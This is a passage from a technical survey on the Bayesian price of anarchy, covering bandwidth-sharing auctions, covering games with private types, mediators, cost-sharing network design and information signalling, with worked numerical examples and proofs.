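Subadditive valuations need not be concave, so a ratio of 2 is possible even with one link and known valuations. In an example by Christodoulou and colleagues, Ann values a share $x$ of the link at $1+0.1x$ when $0<x<1$, and values the whole link at 2. Ben values a share $x$ at $0.1x$. In equilibrium both bid 0.025 and each gets half the link. Welfare is then 1.1, but it would be 2 if Ann got the whole link.

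Ann wants the whole link, but she cannot get it by raising her bid, because Ben keeps a small share as long as he bids anything. As we make the 0.1 in both valuations smaller, the ratio approaches 2. For subadditive valuations, the worst pure equilibrium with known valuations is therefore as bad as any equilibrium with independent private valuations.

Christodoulou and colleagues showed that no sharing rule avoids this loss if multiplying every bid by the same number leaves the allocation unchanged and each player's payment depends only on her own bids. Their example has the same structure as the one with 100 items and two subadditive bidders in separate first-price auctions, but with a large enough share of a link in place of a whole item. With 10,000 links the ratio is at least 1.96, and it approaches 2 as the number of links grows. The players can randomise in this example because their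 valuations jump at certain shares and so are not concave.

### One link with private valuations

For one link and concave valuations, Caragiannis and Voudouris proved the same bound of 2 with a fixed bid instead of a random one. Let $z$ be the share that Ann would get on average in the optimum, given her own valuation. Let $P$ be the total of the others' bids and $G$ its expected value. Ann considers bidding $zG$. Her share would then be

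$$\frac{zG}{zG+P}\;\ge\;z\cdot\frac{G}{G+P}.$$

Because $v$ is concave, this share is worth at least $v(z)\,G/(G+P)$ to Ann. The fraction $G/(G+P)$ is a convex function of $P$, so its average is at least its value at $P=G$, which is 1/2. Her payoff is therefore at least $\tfrac12v(z)-zG$. Also by concavity, $v(z)$ is at least the average value of her share in the optimum. The rest of the proof is the same as for subadditive valuations. Ann can use the average share $z$ directly, so she does not have to imagine particular rivals.

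This bid also gives a bound for several links. If Ann bids $z_jG_j$ on each link $j$, her share of each link is at least $\theta z_j$, where $\theta$ is the smallest of the fractions $G_j/(G_j+P_j)$. Her value is then at least $\theta\,v(z)$. Since $\theta$ is at least $1/(1+\sum_jP_j/G_j)$, and the sum averages $m$, the expected value of $\theta$ is at least $1/(m+1)$. The Bayesian price of anarchy for concave valuations on $m$ links is therefore at most $m+1$. For 100 links, it is between 5.5 and 101.

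For one link, the bound of 2 may be too high, but the true figure is above 4/3. Caragiannis and Voudouris asked whether it might be exactly 4/3 and knew of no Bayes-Nash equilibrium with a higher ratio. A small change to the example with the crowd produces one. Suppose Ann values the link at 1 per unit with probability 3/4 and has no use for it otherwise, while the crowd values it at 0.4 per unit. Only Ann knows whether she needs the link.

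In equilibrium the crowd bids 1/4 in total. When Ann needs the link, she also bids 1/4 and gets half of it, and the price is 1/2. When she does not, the price is only 1/4. A unit of money therefore buys a small player

$$\tfrac34\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot4=2.5$$

units of bandwidth on average, which are worth exactly 1 to her, so she has no reason to change her bid. Expected welfare is $\tfrac34(0.5+0.2)+\tfrac14\cdot0.4=0.625$. The expected optimum is $\tfrac34\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot0.4=0.85$, so the ratio is 1.36.

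If the crowd knew when Ann needed the link, it would bid only 0.16 at those times and leave her 60 percent of the bandwidth. Average welfare would rise to 0.67. Because the crowd doesn't know when she needs it, it bids more, hoping to get cheap bandwidth when she is absent, and takes too much from her when she is present.

The exact figure for one link therefore lies between 1.36 and 2. It seems to be still open, and the 2026 paper by Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis mentions no improvement on the upper bound. A lower upper bound will need a different kind of proof, because the argument from a single deviation cannot give less than 2 even with known valuations. In the worst case for 4/3, Ann's payoff is 1/4, the crowd's payoff is close to zero, and the crowd bids 1/4. Suppose a proof shows that total payoffs are at least $\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}$ minus $\mu$ times the rivals' bids, weighted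 by each player's optimal share. In this example the inequality becomes

$$\tfrac14\;\ge\;\lambda-\tfrac{\mu}{4}.$$

The resulting bound on the ratio, $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$, is then at least 2. The actual ratio is lower because welfare also includes Ann's own bid of 1/4, which such a proof leaves out.

With known valuations, the bound of 2 also applies to coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore to the long-run outcome of no-regret learning. Caragiannis and Voudouris found no coarse correlated equilibrium on a single link other than the pure one, but they could not rule one out. In simulations by Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, five players who adjusted their bids with a standard learning algorithm approached the pure equilibrium. With private valuations, learning might lead to worse results. The ratio can reach 1.40 if bids are drawn from a joint distribution that depends on everyone's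 valuations.

When players have limited budgets, researchers usually count each player's value only up to her budget. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) shows that the price of anarchy by this measure is exactly 2 for one link with known valuations. For independent private valuations and budgets, Christodoulou and colleagues proved a bound of 2.618 for one link.

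Correlated valuations remain an open problem even without budgets. The deviation to $zG$ requires the expected total of the others' bids not to depend on Ann's valuation. If valuations are correlated, her rivals may bid most when she should get a large share, and the players' hypothetical payments can then add up to more than the actual bids. Caragiannis and Voudouris could neither prove a constant bound for one link with correlated valuations nor find an example in which the ratio grows without limit.

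## Choosing which resources to cover when each player knows only her own options

In the hidden-link game of the previous section, a planner who wrote everyone's bidding rules in advance could have avoided all of the loss. In other games, even such a planner falls short of the optimum. If players choose which places to serve and each knows only her own options, two of them may choose the same place even when both want only what is best for the group. The Bayesian price of anarchy includes this loss. For such covering games, it is 2 when types are known and when they are private and independent. When types are correlated, it grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of players, but selfishness accounts for a factor of at most 2.

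### Vans and villages

Suppose Ann and Ben each drive a lunch van to one village. Lunch service in a village has a fixed value, and a second van adds nothing. A driver alone in a village earns the full value. If both drivers choose the same village, they undercut each other until neither earns anything and the residents keep the full value. Welfare is the total value of lunch service in the villages served, whether the drivers or the residents get it.

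Ann can reach East and West, each worth 1. Ben can reach East or a hamlet worth nothing. In the optimum, Ann serves West and Ben serves East, and welfare is 2. But there is also an equilibrium with welfare 1, in which Ann serves East and Ben serves the hamlet, because Ann would earn no more by switching to West and Ben would earn nothing in East while Ann is there.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that the ratio never exceeds 2 in a large class of games like this one, called valid utility games. In such a game, a function $f$ gives the welfare that any set of actions produces. Adding an action never lowers welfare, and it adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The players' payoffs total at most the welfare, and each player earns at least what she adds:

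$$u_i(a)\;\ge\;f(a)-f(a_{-i}).$$

If every player earns exactly what she adds, as the van drivers do, the game is a basic utility game. If two vans in the same village shared the customers instead, each driver would earn half the value while adding nothing, and the game would be valid but not basic. The applications Fujii lists include volunteers who choose tasks and wireless devices that choose base stations.

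To prove the bound, let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ an optimal outcome, and treat both as sets of actions. Each player considers switching to her own action in the optimum. At equilibrium this cannot pay, so

$$u_i(a)\;\ge\;f(a_{-i}\cup\{a_i^*\})-f(a_{-i})\;\ge\;f(a\cup\{a_1^*,\dots,a_i^*\})-f(a\cup\{a_1^*,\dots,a_{i-1}^*\}).$$

The second step uses diminishing returns, since $a_i^*$ adds no more to the larger set on the right than to the smaller set on the left. When we sum over the players, neighbouring terms cancel and leave $f(a\cup a^*)-f(a)$, which is at least $\mathrm{OPT}-W$. Payoffs total at most $W$, so $W\ge\mathrm{OPT}-W$ and the ratio is at most 2. This is a smoothness proof with $\lambda=\mu=1$, so the bound also covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria.

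### When neither driver sees the other's options

In Fujii's Bayesian version, a player's type determines which actions she can take. Suppose three villages, A, B and C, are each worth 1. Ann and Ben come from different directions, and roadworks close one of Ann's three roads and one of Ben's. All closures are equally likely and independent, and each driver knows only their own. Each can still reach two villages, so they could always serve different ones, and the optimum is 2.

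Assume for now that Ann and Ben care only about welfare. They agree in advance that Ann will go to A if she can and otherwise to B, while Ben will go to C if he can and otherwise to B. They both go to B if Ann cannot reach A and Ben cannot reach C, which has probability 1/9. Ann could then have gone to C, or Ben to A, but neither knows about the other's closure. Expected welfare is 17/9.

No other agreement does better. Let $p\le q$ be the probabilities with which Ann visits her two least visited villages. She can reach any given village only two thirds of the time, so $p+q\ge1/3$. Ben does best to go to the village she visits least or, if his road there is closed, to the next one. They then meet with probability

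$$\tfrac23p+\tfrac13q=\tfrac13(p+q)+\tfrac13p\;\ge\;\tfrac19.$$

The strategy representability gap measures this kind of loss. Written so that it is at least 1, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{OPT}(t)}{\max_s\,\mathbb{E}_t\,W(t;s(t))},$$

where $s$ consists of one rule per player, from her own type to an action. The denominator is the best result for a planner who writes all the rules in advance. For the three villages, the gap is 18/17, or about 1.06.

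Now suppose that the drivers care only about their own earnings. If each picks at random between the two villages they can reach, each is in every village a third of the time. Neither can avoid the other by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. They meet a third of the time, and expected welfare is 5/3. No equilibrium is worse, because a driver who always picks the less crowded of two villages meets the other at most a third of the time. The Bayesian ratio for this game is therefore

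$$\frac{2}{5/3}=\frac{18}{17}\cdot\frac{17}{15}=1.2.$$

Missing information contributes a factor of 1.06, and the drivers' failure to settle on the best rules contributes 1.13.

### How much missing information can cost

For independent types, Fujii proved that the gap is at most e/(e−1), about 1.58. In the proof, as in routing, each driver draws imaginary types for the others and goes where the optimum would send her if these were real. Driver $i$ then serves a given village with the same probability $p_i$ as in the optimum, but the drivers now choose independently.

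Let $q$ be the probability that the optimum serves this village, which is at most $\sum_ip_i$. With independent choices, the probability that at least one van arrives is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)\;\ge\;1-e^{-\sum_ip_i}\;\ge\;1-e^{-q}\;\ge\;\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)q.$$

The last step holds because $1-e^{-q}$ is concave in $q$ and the two sides are equal at $q=0$ and $q=1$. Summing over the villages gives the bound. For other functions $f$ with diminishing returns, Fujii uses a theorem by Vondrák on how much value a random set can lose when its elements appear independently.

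This bound cannot be improved. Suppose there are 1,000 drivers and 1,000 villages, and each driver can reach about 14 villages selected at random. The drivers can almost always each go to a different village, so the optimum is close to 1,000. Under any set of rules, however, the drivers choose independently, and no driver goes to any particular village with a probability above 1.4 percent. On average one driver goes to each village, but about 37 percent of the villages get none. Under the best rules, the drivers serve at most 638 villages on average.

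With correlated types, the gap has no upper limit. Fujii mentions weather and traffic conditions as types that may be correlated. With 100 drivers, his example for this case has ten regions, and each driver can reach one village in each region. That village is the same for all drivers in nine of the regions and different for each driver in the tenth. Nobody knows which region is the tenth, and a driver's ten villages all look alike to her, like the links in the routing game with correlated destinations.

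In the optimum, all the drivers go to the tenth region and serve 100 villages. But whatever rules they follow, each picks that region with probability 1/10, so they serve at most ten villages there on average. The other nine regions add at most one village each. Even cooperative drivers therefore serve at most 19 villages on average, and the gap is at least 100/19, or about 5.3. For $n$ drivers and $\sqrt n$ regions, it is at least $\sqrt n/2$.

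Fujii also showed that the gap is never more than about $3.6\sqrt n$. An action is frequent for a type if the optimum assigns it to a player of that type with probability at least $1/\sqrt n$, and rare otherwise. Each type has at most $\sqrt n$ frequent actions, which we can number. One rule has every player take her first frequent action, another has every player take her second, and so on. Together, these rules use every frequent action, and there are at most $\sqrt n$ of them, so by diminishing returns at least one achieves $1/\sqrt n$ of the value of all frequent actions combined. The rare actions add at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$ times what the players achieve by drawing their actions at random with the optimum's probabilities.

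Both bounds require a single function $f$ that applies whatever the types are. Without it, the gap can be as large as the number of players. Suppose 100 players, numbered from 1 to 100, must each guess a secret number $x$ between 0 and 99, and welfare is the number of correct guesses. Player $i$ learns only the last two digits of $ix+y$, where $y$ is another random number. Players 1 and 2 could find $x$ by subtracting what they know, but neither knows anything about $x$ on her own. On average, one player guesses correctly, while the optimum is 100 correct guesses.

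### Selfishness costs at most a factor of two

Equilibrium welfare is always at least half of the planner's best result, however large the gap is. Each player can switch to the planner's rule for her own type without knowing anything about the others, so Vetta's proof applies to every type profile, with the actions that the planner's rules prescribe in place of $a^*$. Averaging over the prior gives the bound, even if types are correlated. In the example with ten regions, any loss beyond a factor of 2 must therefore come from missing information.

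For independent types, the Bayesian price of anarchy is 2, which is lower than the bound of 2 · 1.58 = 3.16 obtained by multiplying the worst cases for selfishness and missing information. Vetta's inequalities still hold if $a$ contains equilibrium actions for one type profile and $a^*$ optimal actions for another, because $f$ gives a value to any mixture of them. Covering games therefore satisfy the stronger smoothness condition from the routing section, so by Roughgarden's extension theorem the factor of 2 also holds for Bayes-Nash equilibria. This means that, with independent types, missing information and selfishness cannot both cause their worst-case losses in the same game. If missing information reduces welfare by a factor of 1.58, selfishness can reduce it by at most a further factor of 1.26.

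### Mediators who collect types

In a communication equilibrium, introduced in the section on routing, a mediator can pool the players' information. Fujii describes this equilibrium as combining the truthful reports of mechanism design with the non-binding recommendations of a correlated equilibrium.

A badly chosen mediator might also make matters worse, but Fujii proved that the ratio is still at most 2 for covering games with independent types. Unlike his bounds in *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games*, this one holds even if the advice to one player depends on another player's type. In the proof, Ann considers reporting an imaginary type, ignoring the advice she gets, and taking the action that would be optimal for her real type and imaginary types of the others. The mediator's advice to the others then doesn't depend on Ann's real type, so we can again exchange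 real and imaginary types.

The proof relies on Ann being able to lie. If the mediator already knows the types, the ratio can exceed 2. Suppose there are 1,000 villages and 500 local drivers, each of whom can reach only one village, chosen at random. Another 500 drivers can go anywhere and have priority, so a local driver earns nothing if one of them goes to the same village. The best plan sends the priority drivers to villages without a local driver, and the two groups together serve 894 villages. But the mediator could pair each priority driver with a random local driver and send both to the same village. The priority drivers have no reason to disobey, because they expect just as much competition from one another everywhere else. Welfare is then 394, so the ratio is 894/394, or about 2.27.

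If the mediator had to rely on reports, a local driver would name the wrong village so that her partner would go there and leave her alone. A Bayesian solution is an equilibrium in which the mediator knows the true types. The table compares Bayesian solutions with the other concepts. The figures for the best equilibrium assume that each player earns exactly what she adds.

| Equilibrium | Worst, independent | Worst, correlated | Best, independent | Best, correlated |
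|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Nash | 2 | order √n | 1.58 | order √n |
| Communication | 2 | order √n | between 1.25 and 1.58 | between 1.25 and order √n |
| Bayesian solution | between 2.27 and 3.16 | order √n | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the first row also hold for coarse correlated equilibria in which a mediator recommends complete strategies without knowing anyone's type.

### What the best equilibrium can achieve

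When a driver earns exactly what she adds to welfare, any move that raises her earnings raises welfare by the same amount. No such move exists at the optimum, so with known types the optimum is an equilibrium. With private types, the same argument applies to rules instead of actions, so the planner's best rules are a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. No Bayes-Nash equilibrium does better, so the loss in the best equilibrium equals the strategy representability gap. For the three villages, the agreement that achieves 17/9 is also an equilibrium between selfish drivers.

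If players can earn more than they add to welfare, even the best equilibrium with known types can lose almost half of the optimal welfare. Suppose Ann has priority in East, which is worth 1.01, and could also serve West, which is worth 1. Ben can serve only East. Ann goes to East in every equilibrium, so welfare is 1.01 instead of the 2.01 it would be if she served West.

A mediator can do better than the planner because her advice to one player can depend on another player's type. In the example with ten regions, she can compare the drivers' lists, find the region where they differ and send everyone there. Every driver then has a village to herself and earns 1, the most she can earn, so nobody has a reason to lie or disobey. The drivers serve all 100 villages, compared with at most 19 without a mediator.

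Players sometimes do have a reason to lie. In a two-player example by Fujii, the sites are a town worth 2, a village worth 1 and a hamlet worth, say, 0.02. Ben is in the town or the hamlet with equal probability and has no choice. Ann can either serve both the town and the hamlet on one tour or go to the village. Welfare is highest if she takes the tour when Ben is in the hamlet and goes to the village when he is in the town, which gives an average of 2.51.

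Ben earns something only if Ann goes to the village. Wherever he is, he will report whatever makes that more likely, so the mediator's advice cannot depend on his report. Without information about Ben, Ann expects to add 1.01 by taking the tour and 1 by going to the village, so she always takes the tour. Welfare is 2.02, no more than without a mediator, and the ratio approaches 1.25 as the hamlet's value shrinks. If the mediator could see where Ben was, Ann would follow the mediator's advice in both cases, and they would reach the optimum.

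### Which optimum to compare with

Researchers disagree about which planner to use as the benchmark. Cominetti and colleagues report that the planner faces the same uncertainty as the players in work by Gairing and colleagues and by Correa and colleagues, but sees all the types in work by Syrgkanis and Roughgarden.

The choice of planner used as the benchmark affects the price of anarchy even in a very small game. In an example by Cominetti and colleagues, two drivers each travel with some probability, here 1/2. A narrow road has a delay equal to the number of drivers on it, and a wide road always has a delay of 1.5. If both drivers plan to use the narrow road, each expects a delay of 1.5 when travelling, the same as on the wide road, so this is an equilibrium. Its expected total delay is 1.5. A planner who must assign the roads in advance gives one to each driver, for an expected total of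 1.25. A planner who sees who is travelling can also send a lone driver down the narrow road, for an expected total of 1.125. The equilibrium delay is 1.2 times the first planner's and about 1.33 times the second's.

One argument for the all-knowing planner is that her optimum is the stricter benchmark, so any upper bound on the ratio that holds for it also holds for the weaker one. Her optimum also stays the same when types become private, since it is the average of the known-type optima, so any change in the ratio must come from the equilibria. The benchmark is sometimes realistic, too. Cominetti and colleagues point out that mapping services can use phone locations to find the best traffic pattern for a particular day. In some games, no one needs to see the types. For example, bids in a first-price auction can carry enough information for simple rules to reach the full optimum.

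The weaker benchmark has the advantage of not attributing losses from missing information to selfishness. In the example with ten regions, the ratio is at least 5.3 even if every driver is perfectly altruistic, so changing what the drivers earn would not bring it below 5.3. In the hidden-link game with 100 links, the ratio is similar, at 5.5, but comes entirely from strategic behaviour. A large Bayesian price of anarchy alone therefore doesn't show whether players need different incentives or better information.

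But players who can communicate can exceed the weaker benchmark. With a mediator, the drivers in the ten regions serve more than five times as many villages as under the planner's best rules, so a ratio based on those rules would fall below 1. The weaker benchmark also does not show how much players could gain by sharing what they know. Keeping the all-knowing optimum and reporting the strategy representability gap alongside the Bayesian ratio is more informative, because dividing the ratio by the gap for a given game gives the loss from strategic behaviour in that game. Dividing the worst-case ratio by the worst-case gap does not give this loss, since the two may come from different games.

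## Sharing the cost of network links: when knowing less helps

Learning one another's types can hurt selfish players, because each uses the information for her own benefit, but it cannot hurt players who all want the best for the group, since they could ignore it. In games where players share the cost of network links, revealing the types can raise the cost of even the best equilibrium by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of players, n. The price of anarchy, a worst-case measure, does not reflect this effect because it is exactly n in these games whether types are known or private.

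### Splitting each link's cost equally

In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied a game in which each player buys a path from an origin to a destination. Each link $e$ has a fixed cost $c_e$, split equally among the players who buy it. An extra buyer therefore makes a link cheaper for the others, whereas an extra driver in the routing games slowed the others down. The total cost is the sum of $c_e$ over all links that at least one player buys.

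Suppose two links connect an origin to a destination, one costing 1 and the other 100, and 100 players want to get from the origin to the destination. If everyone buys the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched to the cheap link would have it to herself and also pay 1, so everyone buying the expensive link is an equilibrium, and it costs 100 times the optimum.

In any equilibrium, the n players together pay at most n times the optimal total cost. Each player can buy the cheapest path for her own trip and pay for all of it. Any solution that serves everyone contains a path for her, so this costs her at most the optimum. She doesn't need to know anyone else's trip to do this, so Alon and colleagues obtain the same bound for private types under every prior, including correlated ones.

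The best equilibrium is much cheaper. To show this, Anshelevich and colleagues use a potential function. If $n_e$ players buy link $e$, let

$$\Phi=\sum_e c_e\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n_e}\right).$$

A player who becomes the third buyer of a link pays a third of its cost and adds the same amount to $\Phi$. Whenever a player switches paths, $\Phi$ therefore changes by the same amount as her payment. At the outcome with the lowest $\Phi$, no player can reduce her payment by switching, so that outcome is an equilibrium. Since $\Phi$ is never below the total cost and never above $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ times the total cost, this equilibrium costs at most $H_n$ times the optimum. For 100 players, $H_n$ is about 5.19. The bound is exact for directed networks, in which links run one way.

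### A neighbour who might need the trunk line

Alon and colleagues adapted the network that reaches this bound to show how private types can help. In a small version, Ann, Ben and Cara want to connect to a hub. A trunk line costs 1.1. Ann could instead buy her own line for 1, and Ben could buy his own for 0.5. Cara can connect only through the trunk, and she needs a connection half the time.

Suppose first that everyone knows when Cara needs the trunk. When she does, Ann joins her because half of the trunk costs 0.55, and Ben joins because a third costs 0.37. The total is 1.1. When Cara does not need the trunk, Ben would have to pay 0.55 to share with Ann, so he buys his own line for 0.5. Ann would then have to pay 1.1 for the trunk alone, so she buys her own line for 1. The total is 1.5, and there is no other equilibrium.

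Now suppose only Cara knows whether she needs the trunk. Even without Ben, Ann expects to pay

$$\tfrac12\cdot0.55+\tfrac12\cdot1.1=0.825$$

for the trunk, so she buys it. Ben then expects to pay 0.37 or 0.55 with equal probability, or 0.46 on average, and he joins as well. This is the only equilibrium.

| | Cara needs the trunk | Cara does not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, Cara's need known | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
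| Equilibrium, Cara's need private | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Optimum | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Keeping Cara's need private achieves the optimum, because Ben would leave if he knew that Cara was absent, and Ann would then leave too. In a larger example, 100 players can share a trunk that costs 1.001. The $i$th player can instead buy her own line for $1/i$, and only the last player's need is uncertain. The equilibrium with private types also costs 1.001, while the equilibria with known types cost 3.09 on average.

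### The same network with other priors

The example is consistent with the rule that the Bayesian price of anarchy is never below the pure one, because that rule compares worst cases, not outcomes under one fixed prior. If we vary the probability that Cara needs the trunk, private types can also make the outcome worse. The optimum is 1.1 throughout.

| Probability that Cara needs the trunk | Average cost, known | Average cost, private |
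|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| 0.18 | 1.43 | 1.70 |
| 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

At a probability of 0.10, Ben prefers his own line even if Ann takes the trunk. Ann would then expect to pay 1.045 for the trunk, so she buys her own line too. If Cara needs the trunk, she has to buy it alone, and the total cost rises to 2.6.

With known types, the worst case for this network is the profile without Cara, where the ratio is 1.5/1.1, or 1.36. With private types, the ratio is 1.54 at a probability of 0.18. So the Bayesian worst case is higher than the pure one even in this network, although private types remove the entire loss at a probability of one half.

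### Three ratios for one prior

To measure the effect of private types, Alon and colleagues divide the expected cost when players know only their own types by the expected cost when all types are public, under the same prior. They compute this ratio for the best outcome that cooperative players can achieve, the best equilibrium and the worst equilibrium. The cooperative ratio, called the strategy representability gap, is at least 1, but the two equilibrium ratios can fall below 1. In the example with three players and a probability of one half, the cooperative ratio is 1 and both equilibrium ratios are 0.85.

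The table gives the lowest and highest ratios for $n$ players and $N$ network nodes, up to constant factors. Types may be correlated. In undirected networks, players can use links in both directions.

| Outcome | Lowest, directed | Highest, directed | Lowest, undirected | Highest, undirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1 | n | 1 | log N |
| Best equilibrium | 1/log n | n | between 1/log n and a constant below 1 | between log N and the smaller of n and log n · log N |
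| Worst equilibrium | 1/n | n | 1/n | n |

Private types can therefore improve the worst equilibrium as much as they can worsen it. Alon and colleagues show this with a network of three nodes, U, V and W. In a version with 11 players, ten travel from U to W. They can take a direct link that costs 1.15, or go through V, using a link from U to V that costs 11 and a link from V to W that costs 1. The eleventh player sometimes needs to get from U to V.

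If everyone knows that she does, all ten going through V is an equilibrium. Each pays 11/11 + 1/10 = 1.1, less than the 1.15 that one player would pay alone on the direct link, and the total cost is 12. If everyone knows that she does not, going through V would cost each of them 1.2, so they all end up on the direct link. With private types, the expected price of going through V is between 1.1 and 1.2, and the bad equilibrium exists only if this price is at most 1.15.

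| Probability that the eleventh player travels | Worst equilibrium, known | Worst equilibrium, private |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.49 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 7.66 | 12 |

At 40 percent, the expected price of anarchy is 1.16, and uncertainty removes the bad equilibrium. At 60 percent, it is 1.14, and the ten players may stay on the expensive route even on days when the eleventh is absent.

One entry in the table depends on an open problem about known types. An equilibrium with private types cannot cost less than the full-knowledge optimum, so private types can lower the cost of the best equilibrium only by as much as the best equilibrium with known types exceeds that optimum. In undirected networks, nobody knows whether the ratio of the best known-type equilibrium's cost to the optimum can grow without limit. *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (2016) reports that the worst known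 examples have small constant ratios, even when all players share a destination. If there is also a player at every node, the ratio has a constant upper bound, which *Improved Price of Anarchy via Predictions* (2022) credits to Bilò and colleagues.

### Where missing information is most expensive

In directed networks, private types can raise the cost by a factor of order n even if the players cooperate. Alon and colleagues construct an example from a geometric pattern of points and lines. One instance has 81 villages and 90 depots. Each depot serves nine villages, each village has ten depots, and any two villages share exactly one depot. Opening the road from the city to a depot costs 1, and the roads from there to the villages are free.

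Each day, one depot is picked at random. Nine players have to reach its nine villages, one each, and a tenth has to reach the depot itself. If they know one another's destinations, they all use that depot and the total cost is 1. This is the only equilibrium, because anyone who used another depot would pay the full cost of its road.

If each of the nine knows only her own village, the right depot is equally likely to be any of the ten that serve it. She picks a wrong one with probability 9/10. Two players who are both wrong never share a road, since their villages have only the right depot in common. Whatever rules they follow, the expected cost is therefore

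$$1+9\cdot\tfrac9{10}=9.1.$$

Undirected links limit this loss to a factor of order log N. Players can agree in advance on a tree that connects all the nodes, and each can then travel along it. Fakcharoenphol and colleagues had shown how to draw such a tree at random so that distances along it exceed the original distances by a factor of order log N on average. The players' total cost then grows by no more than this factor, whatever their destinations are, and they don't need to know the prior. More generally, Alon and colleagues proved that cooperative players who share a public random draw can guarantee the same ratio without knowing the prior as they can by knowing it.

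The loss can be of order log N. The proof uses a problem in which customers arrive one at a time and a planner must connect each to a root before seeing the next. Even if the planner remembers all earlier customers, its cost can be of order log N times the optimum on average. Players who each know only their own location have less information than the planner, so they cannot do better.

### Good equilibria with private types

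In that lower bound, the customers' locations are correlated. Syrgkanis showed in *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* that if locations are independent and all players connect to the same root, missing information raises the cost by at most a factor of 3. The proof again uses imaginary types. Before learning their own locations, the players publicly draw an imaginary location for each player and plan the cheapest network that connects these locations to the root $r$. Each player then buys the whole planned network and a cheapest path from her real location to it. In the final solution she can drop any links she does not need.

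On average, the planned network costs as much as the optimum, because real and imaginary locations have the same distribution. Let $t$ be the real locations, $s$ the imaginary ones, and $d(x,S)$ the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to the nearest point in $S$. The extra paths cost at most

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,d\big(t_i,\{r\}\cup s_{-i}\big)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,d\big(t_i,\{r\}\cup t_{-i}\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{OPT}(t).$$

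We leave out player $i$'s own imaginary location, and doing so can only lengthen her path. Because locations are independent, we can then replace the other players' imaginary locations with their real ones.

The last step uses the cheapest tree that joins the players' locations and the root by direct paths between them. Each player has her own path in this tree towards the root, which costs at least as much as reaching the nearest other location or the root. The tree costs at most twice the optimum, which may also use branching points elsewhere. Adding the cost of the planned network gives the factor of 3.

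Good equilibria also exist when players are selfish. The expected value of $\Phi$ is a potential function for the game with private types, so the rules that minimise it form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. By the same comparison as before, this equilibrium costs at most $H_n$ times what cooperative players can achieve. Alon and colleagues had already proved this step for every prior. With independent locations and a common root, the best equilibrium therefore costs at most $3H_n$ times the full-knowledge optimum, or about 15.6 times for 100 players. Syrgkanis proved a factor of 5 instead of 3 for players with different destinations in an undirected network, provided that all players draw their origin and destination from the same distribution. The true factors may be lower than these upper bounds.

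### Other ways to split the cost

With equal shares, the price of anarchy is already n when types are known, so private types cannot make it worse, though they can under better sharing rules. When the players of an undirected network all connect to one root and know one another's locations, some rules have a constant price of anarchy. Under one such rule, the designer ranks the players, and the highest-ranked player who uses a link pays its full cost.

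In *Designing Networks with Good Equilibria under Uncertainty*, Christodoulou and Sgouritsa (2015) showed that the designer can find a good ranking knowing only the probabilities that players will take part, as long as the players take part independently and know who else is present.

Christodoulou, Leonardi and Sgouritsa proved in *Designing Cost-Sharing Methods for Bayesian Games* that if the players don't know who is present, no rule that always collects exactly the cost of the links guarantees a constant price of anarchy. In an instance of their example, 100 farms each have a direct link to the root costing 1 and a link to a common junction costing 0.1. Each farm has a customer with probability 10 percent. In the optimum, all customers meet at the junction and use a single farm's direct link, for an expected cost of at most 2. It is also an equilibrium for each customer to buy her own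 direct link, for an expected total of 10. To share another farm's link, a customer would pay 0.2 to reach it through the junction. With probability 90 percent that farm would have no customer, and she would pay the full cost of its link. She would therefore expect to pay at least 1.1, rather than the 1 she pays now. If she knew which farms had customers, she could pick one of their links. For N possible locations, the price of anarchy is at least $\sqrt N/2$.

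The designer can restore a constant price of anarchy by requiring payments to equal the cost only in equilibrium. She assigns each location a path in advance and charges a prohibitive price for any other path. Fixed prices that cover the cost on average also achieve a constant price of anarchy, and they give each player a best choice whatever the others do.

Players' information about each other can also be useless to the designer. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) designs payoffs for players who observe only some of the others. When the objective is supermodular, meaning that an action adds more value when more players have already acted, the best payoffs require no communication between players.

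### How much a sender can gain by hiding information

In the trunk example, someone who controlled what Ann and Ben learned could cut the cost from 1.3 to 1.1. Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling*, gave a general limit on such gains. They consider a random state, such as the location of roadworks, that affects the players' costs. A sender observes the state and wants to minimise the players' total cost. Before the draw, she commits to a rule for what to tell them. The result covers four kinds of signalling scheme, each at least as powerful as the one before:

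| Scheme | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| Full information | Tells everyone the state |
| Public | Sends everyone the same message, which may be vague |
| Private | Sends each player a separate recommendation that she wants to follow after seeing it |
| Ex-ante private | Sends recommendations that each player prefers to opting out, judged before she sees hers |

Let $r$ be the highest price of anarchy among the games that can arise once the state is known. Then no scheme in the list can reduce the cost by more than a factor of $r$ compared with the best scheme of an earlier kind. Nachbar and Xu judge each scheme by its worst equilibrium. Their proof compares every scheme with full information:

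$$C_{\text{full information}}\;\le\;r\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{OPT}\;\le\;r\,C_{\text{any scheme}}.$$

The first inequality applies the definition of the price of anarchy to each state. The second holds because no scheme can cost less than the optimum. The same limit applies to games where players maximise non-negative payoffs.

The trunk example fits this result if we treat Cara's need as the state and tell it only to her. The gain is a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, which is below the limit of 1.36.

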